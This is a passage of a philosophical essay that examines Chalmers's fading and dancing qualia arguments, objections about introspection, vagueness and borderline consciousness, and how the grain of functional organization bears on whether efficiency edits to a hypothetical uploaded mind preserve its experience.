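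Mogensen points to a theory on which healthy people's judgments could fail to match their experiences. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, activity confined to certain regions at the back of the brain can produce visual experience. The person might then be unable to report that experience. Other researchers think that conscious vision requires activity across much of the brain, and the dispute remains open. Even if Lamme is right, being unable to report an experience is quite different from Joe's situation, because Joe makes confident but wrong reports about the uniforms in front of him.

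### When colour disappears and nobody misses it

Healthy people can also fail to notice surprising things about what they see. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The participants were asked only to explore 360-degree films of real scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal. They saw four ordinary 20-second clips, then a fifth that began in full colour. Seven seconds into the fifth clip, the colour began to drain from everything except a circle that followed the person's gaze. This took five seconds, and the rest of the scene stayed black and white for the remaining eight.

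The experimenters then asked whether the participants had noticed anything. With the smallest circle, which had a radius of 10 degrees and covered less than 5 per cent of the visual field, 30 per cent had noticed nothing. That share rose to 50 per cent with a radius of 17.5 degrees, 65 per cent with 25 degrees and 83 per cent with 32.5 degrees. Each size was tested on a separate group of 40 people. In a second experiment, another 20 people knew about the trick and watched for it, pressing a button when they saw the colour go. They did much better, but on average they still stopped detecting the loss reliably once the coloured circle reached a radius of about 37.5 degrees. A circle of that size covers less than a third of what people see in everyday life.

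It is hard to tell what these people were wrong about. Perhaps the outer part of their experience turned grey and they missed it, which would be the closest parallel to Joe. Perhaps that part had never contained much colour, so their experience hardly changed during the clip, but they had always been wrong about how colourful it was. Or perhaps their brains filled in the missing colour, so they were wrong about the orchestra but right about how it looked to them. Cohen and colleagues conclude that our sense of a richly coloured world is largely incorrect. However, Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, cautions that people may do badly at tasks that probe their visual experience because the tasks require complicated decisions, not because the experience is poor.

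*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) is a small follow-up on the role of memory. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Six then saw part of a familiar scene just before turning their heads toward the next part, and the other six saw a plain grey image first. On the last turn, the new view had colour only inside a 25-degree circle at its centre.

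Two of the six people who had seen the familiar scene noticed that the rest was grey, and none of the other six people did. Zivsak and colleagues suggest that remembering a place shapes both what people expect to see there and what they notice when that expectation fails. This result is only a hint, because if exactly two of the twelve people were going to notice anyway, both would be in the first group by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

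Joe's case is different, because he is wrong about uniforms he is staring at, while these people missed something at the edge of their vision. When Cohen and colleagues showed their participants what had happened, every one of them could see the grey and was astonished to have missed it. Nobody could show Joe his mistake this way, because he would respond to any demonstration exactly as Dave would. Chalmers can therefore accept the results, but they weaken the general confidence in introspection that makes his premise attractive, since most people would confidently expect to notice if 95 per cent of the world lost its colour.

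The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this confidence was never justified. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), he describes human introspection as highly unreliable, even about current experiences. He had already objected to Chalmers on these grounds in 2010. Some people say their experience at any moment is full of detail, including the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel thinks the two sides really disagree about experience, so at least one must be radically wrong, though both include healthy, thoughtful people. If he is right, it isn't absurd for Joe to be wrong about how rich his experience is, although Joe's mistake is stranger because it extends to the things he is attending to.

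Appealing to introspection's good record has another problem. Mckilliam (2025) describes sceptics who argue that nobody can detect introspective errors in practice, or perhaps even in principle, because experience is private and introspection is complicated. If they are right, the scarcity of known errors like Joe's is little evidence that such errors are rare. Researchers often check people's reports of their experience against their behaviour, but this check can't reveal Joe's error because he behaves just like Dave.

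### Trusting Joe but not Robot

Schwitzgebel's 2024 objection starts from the reader Chalmers hopes to persuade, and it doesn't require introspection to be unreliable in ordinary people. This reader suspects that Robot feels nothing, even though Robot says it has vivid experiences. The reader must already distrust what Robot says, or there would be no need for an argument. But Joe says the same things, and his brain is already partly like Robot's, so it is unclear why the reader should trust him. We could extend our trust in Dave along the series toward Robot, or extend the distrust of Robot back toward Dave. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer the first option, or to stop at any particular point.

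Insisting that genuine introspection is never wrong wouldn't help, because the reader could then doubt whether Joe is genuinely introspecting or only doing whatever Robot does when it produces the same words.

Schwitzgebel also explains why we should expect Joe's mistake. Imagine, for simplicity, that one part of the brain does all the introspecting by sending queries to other parts and interpreting the replies. Suppose also that the chips that replaced Joe's visual areas have no experience of red to report. They still send back the same signal that the neurons would have sent, because the engineers designed them to, so the introspecting part concludes that there is an experience of red. Schwitzgebel compares this to somebody looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. They will say that the tree is green, however good their eyesight. He calls his model of introspection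 a cartoon, but more realistic models would face the same problem, since the chips reproduce every signal on which a judgment could depend.

Chalmers has an answer to part of this. If Robot has no experience, there is nobody to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a subject who can be wrong about his experience. This difference is real and explains why Joe's errors seem more disturbing than Robot's, but it doesn't give Joe any better access to his experience. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on neurons, and that chips can take over the neurons' work, should already expect Joe to be wrong. They can say that Dave's experiences cause his judgments, while in Joe something else has begun to cause the same judgments. The argument may still trouble someone who has no firm opinion about chips, because it shows how neatly experience, judgment and behaviour would fit together if Chalmers were right.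 It shouldn't do much to persuade someone who suspects that they don't fit together so neatly.

Schwitzgebel accepts something close to Chalmers's conclusion. The universe probably contains many intelligent species made in very different ways, and he thinks it would be suspiciously lucky if humans were among the few made of the right stuff for consciousness.

### Noticing a change when memory changes too

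The dancing argument requires Dave to miss a change, and he might do so without being irrational. Van Heuveln and colleagues accuse Chalmers of confusing a change of experience with an experience of change. If a woman in Paris sees red and a moment later a man in Rome sees blue, the two experiences differ, but neither person experiences the difference. In their version of the argument, a man called Bob has his natural visual cortex and a silicon copy connected to the rest of his brain in turn. They call him CarboBob while the natural cortex is connected and SiliBob while the copy is. Chalmers's description suggests a spectator inside Bob's head who watches the colours alternate, but the visual cortex is part of the system that sees and doesn't send pictures to a spectator.

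They then argue that SiliBob, once connected, wouldn't experience any change. To notice that the apple used to be red, he would have to remember how it looked. Van Heuveln and colleagues think that the brain remembers a colour by reusing some of the machinery used to see it. That machinery is in the visual cortex, which the switch has just replaced. So SiliBob sees a blue apple and remembers it as blue, and he has no reason to be surprised.

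In another version of the story, each flip of the switch makes a machine instantly copy Bob's whole brain in the other material and destroy the original. The new silicon brain is in the same state it would be in if no carbon brain had preceded it, so whether CarboBob saw red a moment ago can't affect what SiliBob experiences now. SiliBob therefore has no way to detect the difference. Chalmers's limit on the size of each swap, meant to avoid creating a new person, would rule this version out. Van Heuveln and colleagues answer that the size is irrelevant, because the disconnected cortex in the original story has no more influence on Bob than a destroyed one would.

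The point about memory makes dancing qualia easier to believe in. Bob is wrong only about how the apple looked a second ago, and false memories are common. The point helps less with a loss of experience. Suppose the silicon cortex makes colours dull instead of changing them to blue. SiliBob sees a dull apple and remembers a dull apple, so he notices no change. But he also judges that the apple looks vivid now, and that judgment is false whatever he remembers. Someone who believes in inverted colours can therefore use this objection to answer the dancing qualia argument, but someone who believes that experience can fade still has to accept that Joe could be badly wrong about his present experience.

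Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, objects from the opposite direction that the subject might notice something. If the brain's activity is partly random, Dave's neurons and the spare circuit won't stay in step. Each might produce normal signals on its own, while switching rapidly between them produces a pattern that neither could produce alone. Aides compares this to two slightly different videos made by the same program, which each look fine but may flicker if their frames are alternated. This is a fair worry about surgery, although Dave could notice a flicker without noticing that red had become blue. The worry doesn't apply to Nora, the upload with the toothache, because a computer can give both versions of her code the same random numbers, and her voltages will then be identical whichever version is running.

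### What this means for an upload

The edit to Nora's program that left every voltage unchanged was about as safe as an efficiency edit could be. But if rational minds can be as wrong about their own experience as Joe is, the argument for its safety fails, and neither her answers nor a complete record of her voltages would reveal a loss of experience.

Small losses could also accumulate. Each of 500 exact edits might remove a little of her experience without giving her or anyone else cause to complain at any stage. If every edit had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm, the chance of harm somewhere in the series would be about 39 per cent. But the chances are probably not independent. All 500 edits are safe if experience depends only on organization at the level of her neurons, but many may be harmful for the same reason if it depends on something finer. A host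 who has made 400 edits without incident has learned nothing about which is true.

Still, the critics' reasons for expecting a loss apply better to Joe than to Nora. Block suspects that chips lack some biological ingredient of experience, but Nora's program runs on chips both before and after the edit. Anyone who thinks she has a toothache that the new code might abolish has to suppose that her pain depends on how the computer calculates each voltage, not just on the result. That person should worry equally about compilers and new processors, which alter the same calculations. A host who makes only exact edits can fairly say that the edits expose Nora to no new kind of danger. But if a rational mind can be badly wrong about its own pain, the host can't use her complaints to show that she still feels the toothache.

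## Whether consciousness could end gradually, suddenly or at no definite point

The fading argument allows experience to disappear between Dave and Robot in two ways. It could fade gradually, in which case someone like Joe would be badly wrong about what he experiences, or it could vanish at a single replacement. Block and Schwitzgebel are willing to accept that someone like Joe could exist. A critic who finds that unbelievable can still resist the argument by defending an abrupt loss, or by denying that every system in the series must either have experience or lack it.

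### A heap of sand

The series from Dave to Robot resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But if we apply that rule 999,999 times, we have to call a single grain a heap.

Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites. A sorites would say that Dave is conscious, that replacing one neuron with a chip never makes a conscious system unconscious, and that Robot is therefore conscious. That would be a bad argument, because a sorites gets its force from ignoring the range of cases between heaps and non-heaps. Chalmers grants that there could be a range between rich experience and none, and his argument allows that a single replacement might take a system from the faintest glimmer of experience to nothing. He rejects the systems in the middle because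 they would be rational and conscious but badly wrong about their own experience.

That answers the charge, but Chalmers allows only that experience can vary from bright to dim, while the sand puzzle is about borderline cases. Some careful speakers would call thirty grains on a table a heap and others wouldn't, and no further fact about the sand would settle who was right.

### Could one neuron make all the difference?

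Chalmers's main objection to an abrupt loss is that it would require a discontinuity in the basic laws of nature. He considers whether experience might depend on neurons in the way that many apparently sudden changes depend on small causes, as when a small push sends a boulder off a ledge. He answers that in such cases the large change still depends continuously on the small one, so intermediate cases exist. The sensitivity usually comes from many gradual effects acting together, and no combination of continuous laws can produce a discontinuous one. If experience were lost in this way, there would still be possible systems with intermediate experience, like Joe.

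Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, accept the mathematics but think it misleads philosophers. What usually matters about a changing system, they argue, is where it settles, because it spends most of its time there, and a tiny change in conditions can abruptly change where it settles. Their example is this equation:

Ḣ = LH + H³ − H⁵

H measures how vivid a person's experience is, Ḣ is the rate at which H changes, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons. L can be negative, so it must be a rescaled count. Vividness is steady when Ḣ is zero, which happens at H = 0, where there is no experience, and wherever L + H² − H⁴ = 0. The highest solution is H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2, and vividness returns to this level after a small disturbance. This solution exists only while L is at least −¼. As L falls from 0 to −¼, the steady vividness falls from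 1 to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the only steady level left is zero, and vividness drops all the way to it.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one. He adds that even in their model, H passes through every value between 0.71 and zero, and that nobody can say whether it does so quickly without further assumptions. The equation supports him on the last point, because just past the threshold, vividness stays near 0.71 for a while before it falls, and it stays there longer when the overshoot is smaller. If the overshoot is a hundred times smaller, the fall takes about ten times as long.

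In the model, whether a given level of vividness is stable does change abruptly. Mogensen replies that stability is arguably not a magnitude, so this doesn't conflict with Chalmers's claim that magnitudes depend on one another continuously. One could propose that a person is conscious only while some quantity is at a stable level. The quantity couldn't be vividness, because anyone with any vividness is conscious, however unstable it is, and Mogensen can't think of another candidate.

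The model avoids the result Chalmers finds so bizarre, in which swapping one neuron back and forth makes a field of experience blink on and off. When L is between −¼ and 0, vividness can also settle at zero, so putting the last neuron back wouldn't restore the experience. But the model also implies that two people with the same neurons and chips, all working in the same way, could differ in experience because of what surgeons had done to them earlier. Sebastián and Martínez have shown that a sudden collapse is mathematically possible without a jump in the underlying equation, but they haven't shown that it is likely.

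Blinking may be less bizarre than it sounds. Mogensen mentions evidence that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, people lose and regain consciousness all day without noticing, because they are not conscious during the gaps.

### Neither vivid nor faded

Mogensen's own reply is that the systems in the middle may be like the thirty grains of sand. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a pattern of activity in neural tissue, much as water is liquid H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Dave's experience of the basketball game is one such pattern, spread across much of his brain. As chips replace his neurons, the pattern continues unchanged because the chips send the signals the neurons would have sent, but it becomes less clear that the pattern is brain activity. A brain with one chip in it is still a brain and a skull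 full of silicon isn't, but between them are systems for which neither the facts nor the meaning of the word "brain" settles whether they are brains.

He compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point, it is indefinite whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it definitely holds no bronze of any other philosopher. In the same way, it is indefinite whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience, such as seeing pale pink uniforms or hearing a distant rumble. It is therefore indefinite whether he experiences anything. Further along the series, the system definitely experiences nothing.

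Mogensen uses a theory on which a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that "brain" could acceptably mean a system with at least 30 per cent neurons, or at least 31 per cent, and so on up to 70, giving 41 possible cut-offs. With half his neurons left, Joe has a brain on the 21 cut-offs from 30 to 50 per cent, so we can say that "Joe has Dave's experience" is true to degree 21/41, or about 0.51. With 40 per cent left, the degree is 11/41, or about 0.27. The claim that experience stops between 50 and 49 per cent is true on only one cut-off, so it isn't true, and the same goes for every other step.

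Nothing in this series fades in the way Chalmers had in mind, and there is no step of which we can truly say that experience stops there. What declines is the degree to which it is true that the system has Dave's experience. (Bostrom's suggestion that the quantity of experience shrinks is a different idea.)

Joe's mistake also disappears. On any cut-off that counts him as having a brain, he has Dave's experience and describes it correctly. On any other cut-off, he has no experience, so he isn't a conscious being who is wrong about it. Joe might still insist that he is *definitely* conscious, which would be false. Mogensen thinks this is harmless, because Robot would say the same, and everyone who takes the argument seriously already allows for Robot's mistake. Chalmers supports his premise about what conscious beings can know with familiar examples. None is an uncontroversial borderline case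 of consciousness, so they aren't evidence of how well a borderline mind would know itself.

### If the word "brain" has a hidden edge

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, deny that a vague sentence can be neither true nor false. They think every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. On their view, there is an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, and removing one particular neuron turns Joe's brain into something else. If experience requires a brain, Joe's experience also ends with that neuron. The other theory has a milder form of the same problem. Experience stops at some step on each of the 41 cut-offs, so it is true that it stops somewhere, although there is no particular step at which it is true that it stops.

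Mogensen thinks it is reasonable to accept a sudden loss of this kind. He imagines repeatedly writing a sentence about someone called Teru who is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing less hard with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter down the page until there is no sentence left, but the last legible sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow. The content stays the same while the writing fades, then disappears all at once when the writing is too faint to form a sentence.

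Experiences also have content, since they present the world as being a certain way. Joe's experience might get worse only in the way the handwriting does, so that the uniforms still look bright red to him until the experience is gone. Mogensen also argues that Joe could hardly be expected to notice. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If they learn about their experience mainly through its content, a change that doesn't affect the content will be very hard to detect.

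Comparing the loss of experience to the end of a sentence works well for readers who think an experience is simply a kind of brain activity, because on their view neither needs a special law of nature. The comparison works less well for Chalmers, who thinks experience is something further that accompanies physical processes by natural law. Such a law would have to specify what happens at each replacement, and a law that mentioned the exact point at which something stops being a brain would be arbitrary in the way he objects to.

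### Must a system be either conscious or not?

Mogensen's main reply requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Just as a dim light is still on, it seems that a faint experience must still be an experience, and that there is nothing between a faint experience and none.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that consciousness has borderline cases because the alternatives are worse. Without such cases, either nothing is conscious, everything is, or a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest. He finds the first two options hard to believe and argues mainly against the third. Most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for processes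 such as memory, speech and planning to use it. Nothing in the theory suggests an exact number of processes the broadcast has to reach.

Consciousness might appear at some threshold, as water turns to ice at a particular temperature. But when water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that it can be cut into blocks or support a coin. Falling asleep or going under anaesthetic doesn't always look like this, because different capacities can go at different times and people sometimes have experiences in both states. If consciousness always switched on sharply while memory, attention and planning changed slowly, it would seem to make little difference to any of them. Even freezing, examined closely enough, passes through intermediate states.

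Perhaps the line between having and lacking experience is sharp, but only a tiny amount of experience appears there. Schwitzgebel asks which animal has so little. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and following it down to the simplest possible case means attributing experience to something like a thermostat.

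Godfrey-Smith (2021) reaches a similar view through biology in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*. Senses and nervous systems evolved gradually, so if materialism is true, experience probably did too, and at some stages it was only partly present. He thinks a point of view can be more or less definite, and disagrees with Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, who compare having one to being a member of the United Nations, which a country either is or isn't. He also distrusts the metaphor of a light that is on or off. People might once have insisted that everything is either alive or not, but biologists now understand life as a cluster of metabolic and reproductive capacities, and viruses have only some of them.

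The evolutionary evidence gives Mogensen only limited support. It is a reason to think that consciousness has borderline cases, but not that a system with all of Dave's abilities could be one. Any borderline cases in our ancestry were probably simple animals with simple abilities, whereas Joe can argue about basketball.

Several philosophers argue that borderline cases of consciousness are impossible because we can't conceive of them. Schwitzgebel describes Michael Antony's version, on which understanding a vague word requires the ability to imagine a series that passes through its borderline cases. For "bald", we imagine men with less and less hair. For "conscious", Antony finds nothing that could vary in the way hair does. It can't be felt qualities, since anything that has them is already conscious, or brain activity, since the ordinary concept of consciousness doesn't specify any physical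 basis.

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, thinks Antony's condition is too weak as stated and possibly too strong as intended, and he proposes another. He argues that every borderline case has a description that would show a competent speaker what makes it borderline. Somebody who earns about $200,000 a year is a borderline case of "rich" in some settings, and anyone who has mastered the word can tell this from the salary. But however fully we describe a creature's brain, we can still conceive of a creature that fits the description and has no experience at all, so the description can't show that the creature is borderline conscious. Descriptions of drowsiness or of very quiet sounds don't help either, because they are compatible with a sharp cut-off. Simon accepts that experience can be more or less intense, but denies that this makes it more or less true that somebody is conscious.

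Schwitzgebel replies that people who try to imagine a borderline state are asking what it would be like to be in one, and there is nothing definite that it would be like. This is like looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald ones. Failing to describe such cases also doesn't show that they don't exist. In 1500, people poorly understood what makes something gold or alive, but their words still referred to real things, including things whose boundaries they would have misjudged.

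Tye accepts that consciousness must be vague if it depends on brain states, but he also finds borderline consciousness inconceivable. To resolve this, his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, proposes that the basic particles of matter have a simple, sharp form of consciousness, which he calls consciousness*. A complex creature acquires it when its parts form representations that are ready to guide action. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the same difficulty arises again, since Tye admits that it can be vague whether the parts form such representations.

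This dispute depends largely on what consciousness is. If it is a brain process or a way of processing information, it has whatever borderline cases the process has, and our trouble imagining them is only weak evidence against them. If it is something further, a law of nature might give it a sharp boundary that the process lacks, although Chalmers himself would find such a boundary arbitrary. Mogensen also points out that the fading argument is meant to persuade people who think that consciousness is brain activity. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so assuming that consciousness has a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that these people are wrong.

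### Replacing only the neurons for sight

The order of replacement creates another difficulty for Mogensen. Suppose the surgeons replace all of Dave's visual neurons with chips and leave the rest alone. A biological theorist might expect the resulting Joe to hear the crowd as well as ever but see nothing. He would definitely be conscious, and he would be wrong to say that he could see the uniforms. This mistake couldn't be attributed to vagueness, because his visual areas would contain no neurons.

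Mogensen avoids this result by assuming that experience is holistic. On this view, the activity that carries sounds is conscious only because it belongs to a larger pattern that joins sights, sounds and everything else Dave is experiencing. Joe's brain still produces that pattern, including the visual information. If the pattern counts as brain activity, Joe has all of Dave's experience, including sight. If it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is indefinite whether the pattern counts, then for each part of the experience it is indefinite whether Joe has it.

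People who lose their sight through brain damage don't lose their hearing with it, and holism doesn't imply that they should. The larger pattern is still a pattern of brain activity, but it lacks the visual information. Joe's case differs because nothing is missing from the pattern, and the only doubt is about the material.

Chalmers can't easily object to holism, because he accepts a version of it. He and Bayne have defended it as an explanation of why a person's experiences at any moment belong to one overall experience. Local theories of visual experience like Lamme's provide one of the main reasons to reject holism, but they also weaken the premise about self-knowledge. Mogensen admits there may be other reasons to reject holism and mentions an argument by Geoffrey Lee that doesn't rely on a local theory.

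But holism is an awkward assumption for biological theorists. They have to say that a visual cortex made entirely of silicon contributes to sight as rich as Dave's, as long as enough of the rest of Joe's brain is still neural. Someone who became a biological theorist because chips seemed unable to support the experience of red will find that hard to accept.

### Could pruning end Nora's experience without a mistaken stage?

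Mogensen doesn't discuss pruning, and extending his reply to it is speculative. Nora, the upload with the toothache, runs on chips before and after every edit, so no edit can make her hardware less clearly a brain. But an edit might make it less clear that her program still does the kind of processing consciousness requires.

Suppose that global workspace theory is true and that Nora's program broadcasts what she sees, hears and feels to a thousand other processes. An optimizer replaces the broadcast, a few processes at a time, with private arrangements that need less computation and lead to the same outputs. After 500 edits, nothing is left that anyone would call a broadcast. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains Blog, holds that on this theory we could stipulate how closely a system must resemble the human broadcasting network to be conscious, but we couldn't discover it.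 There might then be a stretch of edits, perhaps from the 150th to the 350th, where Nora was neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. Before that stretch, she would be right when she said she had a toothache. After it, she wouldn't be conscious, so she couldn't have a mistaken belief about her experience. Within it, each way of making "broadcast" precise would make her either conscious and right or not conscious at all. The fading argument couldn't show that these edits were harmless, because it depends on finding a conscious and mistaken mind somewhere in the series.

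But this account assumes that the altered brain definitely has no experience other than the original brain's, which is much less plausible for pruning than for surgery. Mogensen can say this about Joe because the chips leave Dave's pattern of activity exactly as it was, whereas pruning changes the pattern. A broadcast that reaches 600 processes may be a borderline case of whatever Nora had at the start, but it may also be a clear case of something smaller, with a correspondingly poorer experience.

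The problem is worse if the optimizer works on one faculty at a time. It might begin with pain and build a shortcut from the signals in Nora's virtual tooth to her complaints, while everything she sees and hears still goes through the broadcast. The shared pattern would be intact but would no longer carry information about the tooth. Nora would then be like the people with brain damage whose overall pattern lacks visual information, except that her behaviour wouldn't have changed. By Mogensen's reasoning, she could be definitely conscious and definitely free of pain. If she still believed that her tooth hurt, she would be as badly wrong as Joe. She would avoid this mistake only if the shortcut had also replaced the belief, leaving only her words.

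The order of the edits therefore matters. Thinning out the whole pattern evenly might take Nora from conscious to unconscious without a stage at which she is mistaken about her own experience, but removing one faculty after another probably wouldn't. Engineers have a reason to remove faculties one at a time, because they would want to start with whichever one uses the most computing power.

If the pattern that matters is a pattern of voltages, the edits that gave Nora faster code and left every voltage unchanged don't make her consciousness vague, because the last program has that pattern as clearly as the first. Those edits also wouldn't cause a collapse like the one in Sebastián and Martínez's equation, unless they reduced whatever L measures in a program. A theory that placed consciousness in the intermediate arithmetic could still allow borderline cases there. With looser edits, there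 would be no exact point at which a host could stop just before Nora's experience was in doubt. To stay well short of the doubtful cases, the host would have to know which pattern mattered and how far each edit had changed it.

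## Which edits keep the same functional organization

The fading and dancing arguments apply to an edit to Nora's program only if the edit leaves her functional organization unchanged. The faster arithmetic clearly did, because every emulated neuron kept its voltage and still responded to the same neighbours. A host who wants much larger savings will have to simplify the neurons or stop modelling them individually, which makes it harder to tell whether the organization is unchanged.

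Chalmers specifies a functional organization by its components, their possible states and the rules that link them. But someone has to choose how to divide the program into components, and the same edit can preserve the organization under one division but not another.

### One part or many

The simplest choice is to treat the whole system as a single component. Computer scientists call this description a finite-state automaton. At each step, the automaton is in one state from a list of states that have no parts. It receives an input, gives an output and moves to another state.

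In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such descriptions are far too easy to satisfy, since even a rock satisfies those without inputs and outputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that an ordinary rock does not satisfy them, because slightly different surroundings could have disrupted the required sequence of states. But he finds that a weaker form of the problem remains.

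If we describe machines as single parts, one can implement another that works very differently. Suppose one machine prints zero whatever number it receives, while a second works out over many steps whether the number is prime, and then prints zero either way. Now give the first machine a memory that records every input, and a dial with spare settings to stand in for any states of the prime-tester that no series of inputs would reach. For each possible record, we can calculate which state the prime-tester would have reached after the same inputs, and count the first machine as being in that state. All its transitions then match the prime-tester's, even for inputs that never arrive, so it implements the prime-tester. Chalmers remarks that, on an account of the mind based on such descriptions, people with the same behaviour would have the same mental life as long as they carried a video camera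 and a dial.

He also cites a standard theorem that any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton with that behaviour. If only that simpler automaton mattered, every exact edit to Nora would be harmless, however much it changed inside her.

Chalmers therefore describes minds with what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Its overall state is a list, with one entry for each part, and every entry has its own rule. A transition looks like this:

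(I, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ]) → ([T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ], O)

Here I is the input, the S's are the present states of the parts, the T's are their next states, and O is the output. The parts must occupy separate regions of the physical system, so that each can vary independently of the others. This is much harder to satisfy. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012; written in 1993) considers an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states. The automaton has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and a physical system that implements it has to follow every one of them with the right successor. A wall or a rock has essentially no chance of doing this by accident.

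The demand for separate regions causes trouble for ordinary computers, though, because an operating system may move the stored voltage of Nora's seven-millionth neuron elsewhere in memory and keep a pointer to the new address. Chalmers suggests handling such cases in two stages. The computer implements a more complicated automaton whose parts stay in place, and that automaton bears a suitable mathematical relation to the neuron-by-neuron one.

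This is sensible, but he doesn't work out which relations are suitable, and an optimizer could exploit the gap. If any calculation is allowed, a log of Nora's inputs would be enough, since anyone with the log and her starting state could calculate every voltage she would have had. Many real optimizations lie between following a pointer to a stored number, which surely preserves her organization, and merely keeping the log, which surely doesn't. One example is packing the voltages of a thousand neurons into one compressed block that the program unpacks when it needs them.

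### Four gates and a table

A circuit with two inputs is enough to show how systems can give the same outputs but be organized differently. The exclusive-or function gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Engineers can build it from four NAND gates, each of which gives 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

The circuit has two inputs, *a* and *b*. Gate G1 receives *a* and *b*. G2 receives *a* and the output of G1, and G3 receives *b* and the output of G1. G4 receives the outputs of G2 and G3, and its output is the answer. The gates settle to the following values.

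| a | b | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An optimizer can replace the gates with a table of four stored digits, 0, 1, 1, 0, and use the two inputs to pick the row. The table gives the same output as the gates for every input. If we describe each device as a single part and read its output only after the gates settle, the two devices also have the same internal organization. Neither needs memory of earlier inputs, so each has just one state and four rules connecting inputs to outputs.

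If we count the parts separately, the gates and the table have little in common. Both have four parts, but the gates change with the inputs and affect one another, while the stored digits never change or affect one another. Nothing in the table does the job of G1, which sends the same value to two other gates.

We can also tell the devices apart by breaking them. If G1 sticks at 0, then G2 and G3 always give 1, so the answer is always 0. Changing one digit in the table changes the answer for only one pair of inputs, so getting the same fault would require changing two digits.

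Suppose the exclusive-or circuit belongs to a larger machine that adds numbers. The swap preserves the machine's organization if we count the whole circuit as one component, but not if we count each gate as a component. Even when we know exactly what the optimizer did, the question of whether it preserved the organization has no answer until we choose a grain.

### How fine is fine enough?

Chalmers asks only that the grain be fine enough to fix the system's behavioural dispositions, and he allows that a level coarser than neurons might be enough. Taken literally, this requirement allows even a description of Nora as a single part, because a complete list of her overall states and the transitions between them fixes everything she would do.

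Chalmers can't intend that, since he denies that behaviour alone settles what a system experiences. His wording is better in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, where he asks for a level fine enough to determine the *causation* of behaviour. This rules out descriptions that omit how the behaviour comes about, but several levels still qualify. We could explain Nora's complaint about her tooth by the activity of brain regions, small groups of cells, single neurons, or the channels that let ions through a neuron's membrane.

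The choice of grain matters a great deal to the host. If Nora's hundred billion neurons could be divided into ten million groups of 10,000 that affected one another only through their average activity, which is improbable, the optimizer could discard the neurons and keep ten million averages. Nora would behave exactly as before, but her organization would be the same only at the grain of groups, not neurons. If groups are what matter for experience, she is as conscious as before, but if neurons matter, Chalmers's principle doesn't guarantee that her experience is preserved.

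Two programs that match neuron for neuron also match group for group, but programs that match group for group may still differ in individual neurons. A principle about groups therefore covers more edits than a principle about neurons, and needs more support. We could try to support it by rerunning the fading argument, replacing one group at a time. Halfway through, Nora behaves as before, but the argument also needs her to *judge* as before. If every neuron's activity stays the same, her judgments can't change. If only the group averages stay the same, her judgments may change, unless the averages alone determine what she thinks. So the group version of the argument works only for people who already believe that her thoughts, at least, depend on nothing finer than those averages.

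Chalmers formulates, for finite-state automata, a version of the principle that the coarsest sufficient description is the one that matters. On this principle, if a mind implements two automata that would each produce its behaviour, and the more complicated one implements the simpler one, the mind owes its mental properties to the simpler one. Combined with the theorem about simpler automata, this makes minds depend on behaviour alone. Chalmers concludes that functionalists who want to avoid this must either reject the principle or stop describing minds as single parts, and he turns to automata with many parts. The principle causes similar trouble there. We can always combine two parts into one larger part with more states, and the result still fixes the behaviour, so someone who keeps preferring the coarser description ends up with one part again.

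Some people who accept the fading argument think it applies only to fine-grained duplicates. They point out that we learn words like "pain" and "sweetness" from particular experiences, and that particular processes underlie those experiences. A program that gives the same answers using different structures might have no pain, or something unlike pain. This seems to be a fair account of what Chalmers's argument supports, but it isn't evidence that a coarser duplicate feels nothing. It also leaves "fine-grained" undefined. A copy that matches a brain neuron for neuron is still coarse compared with one that matches it molecule for molecule.

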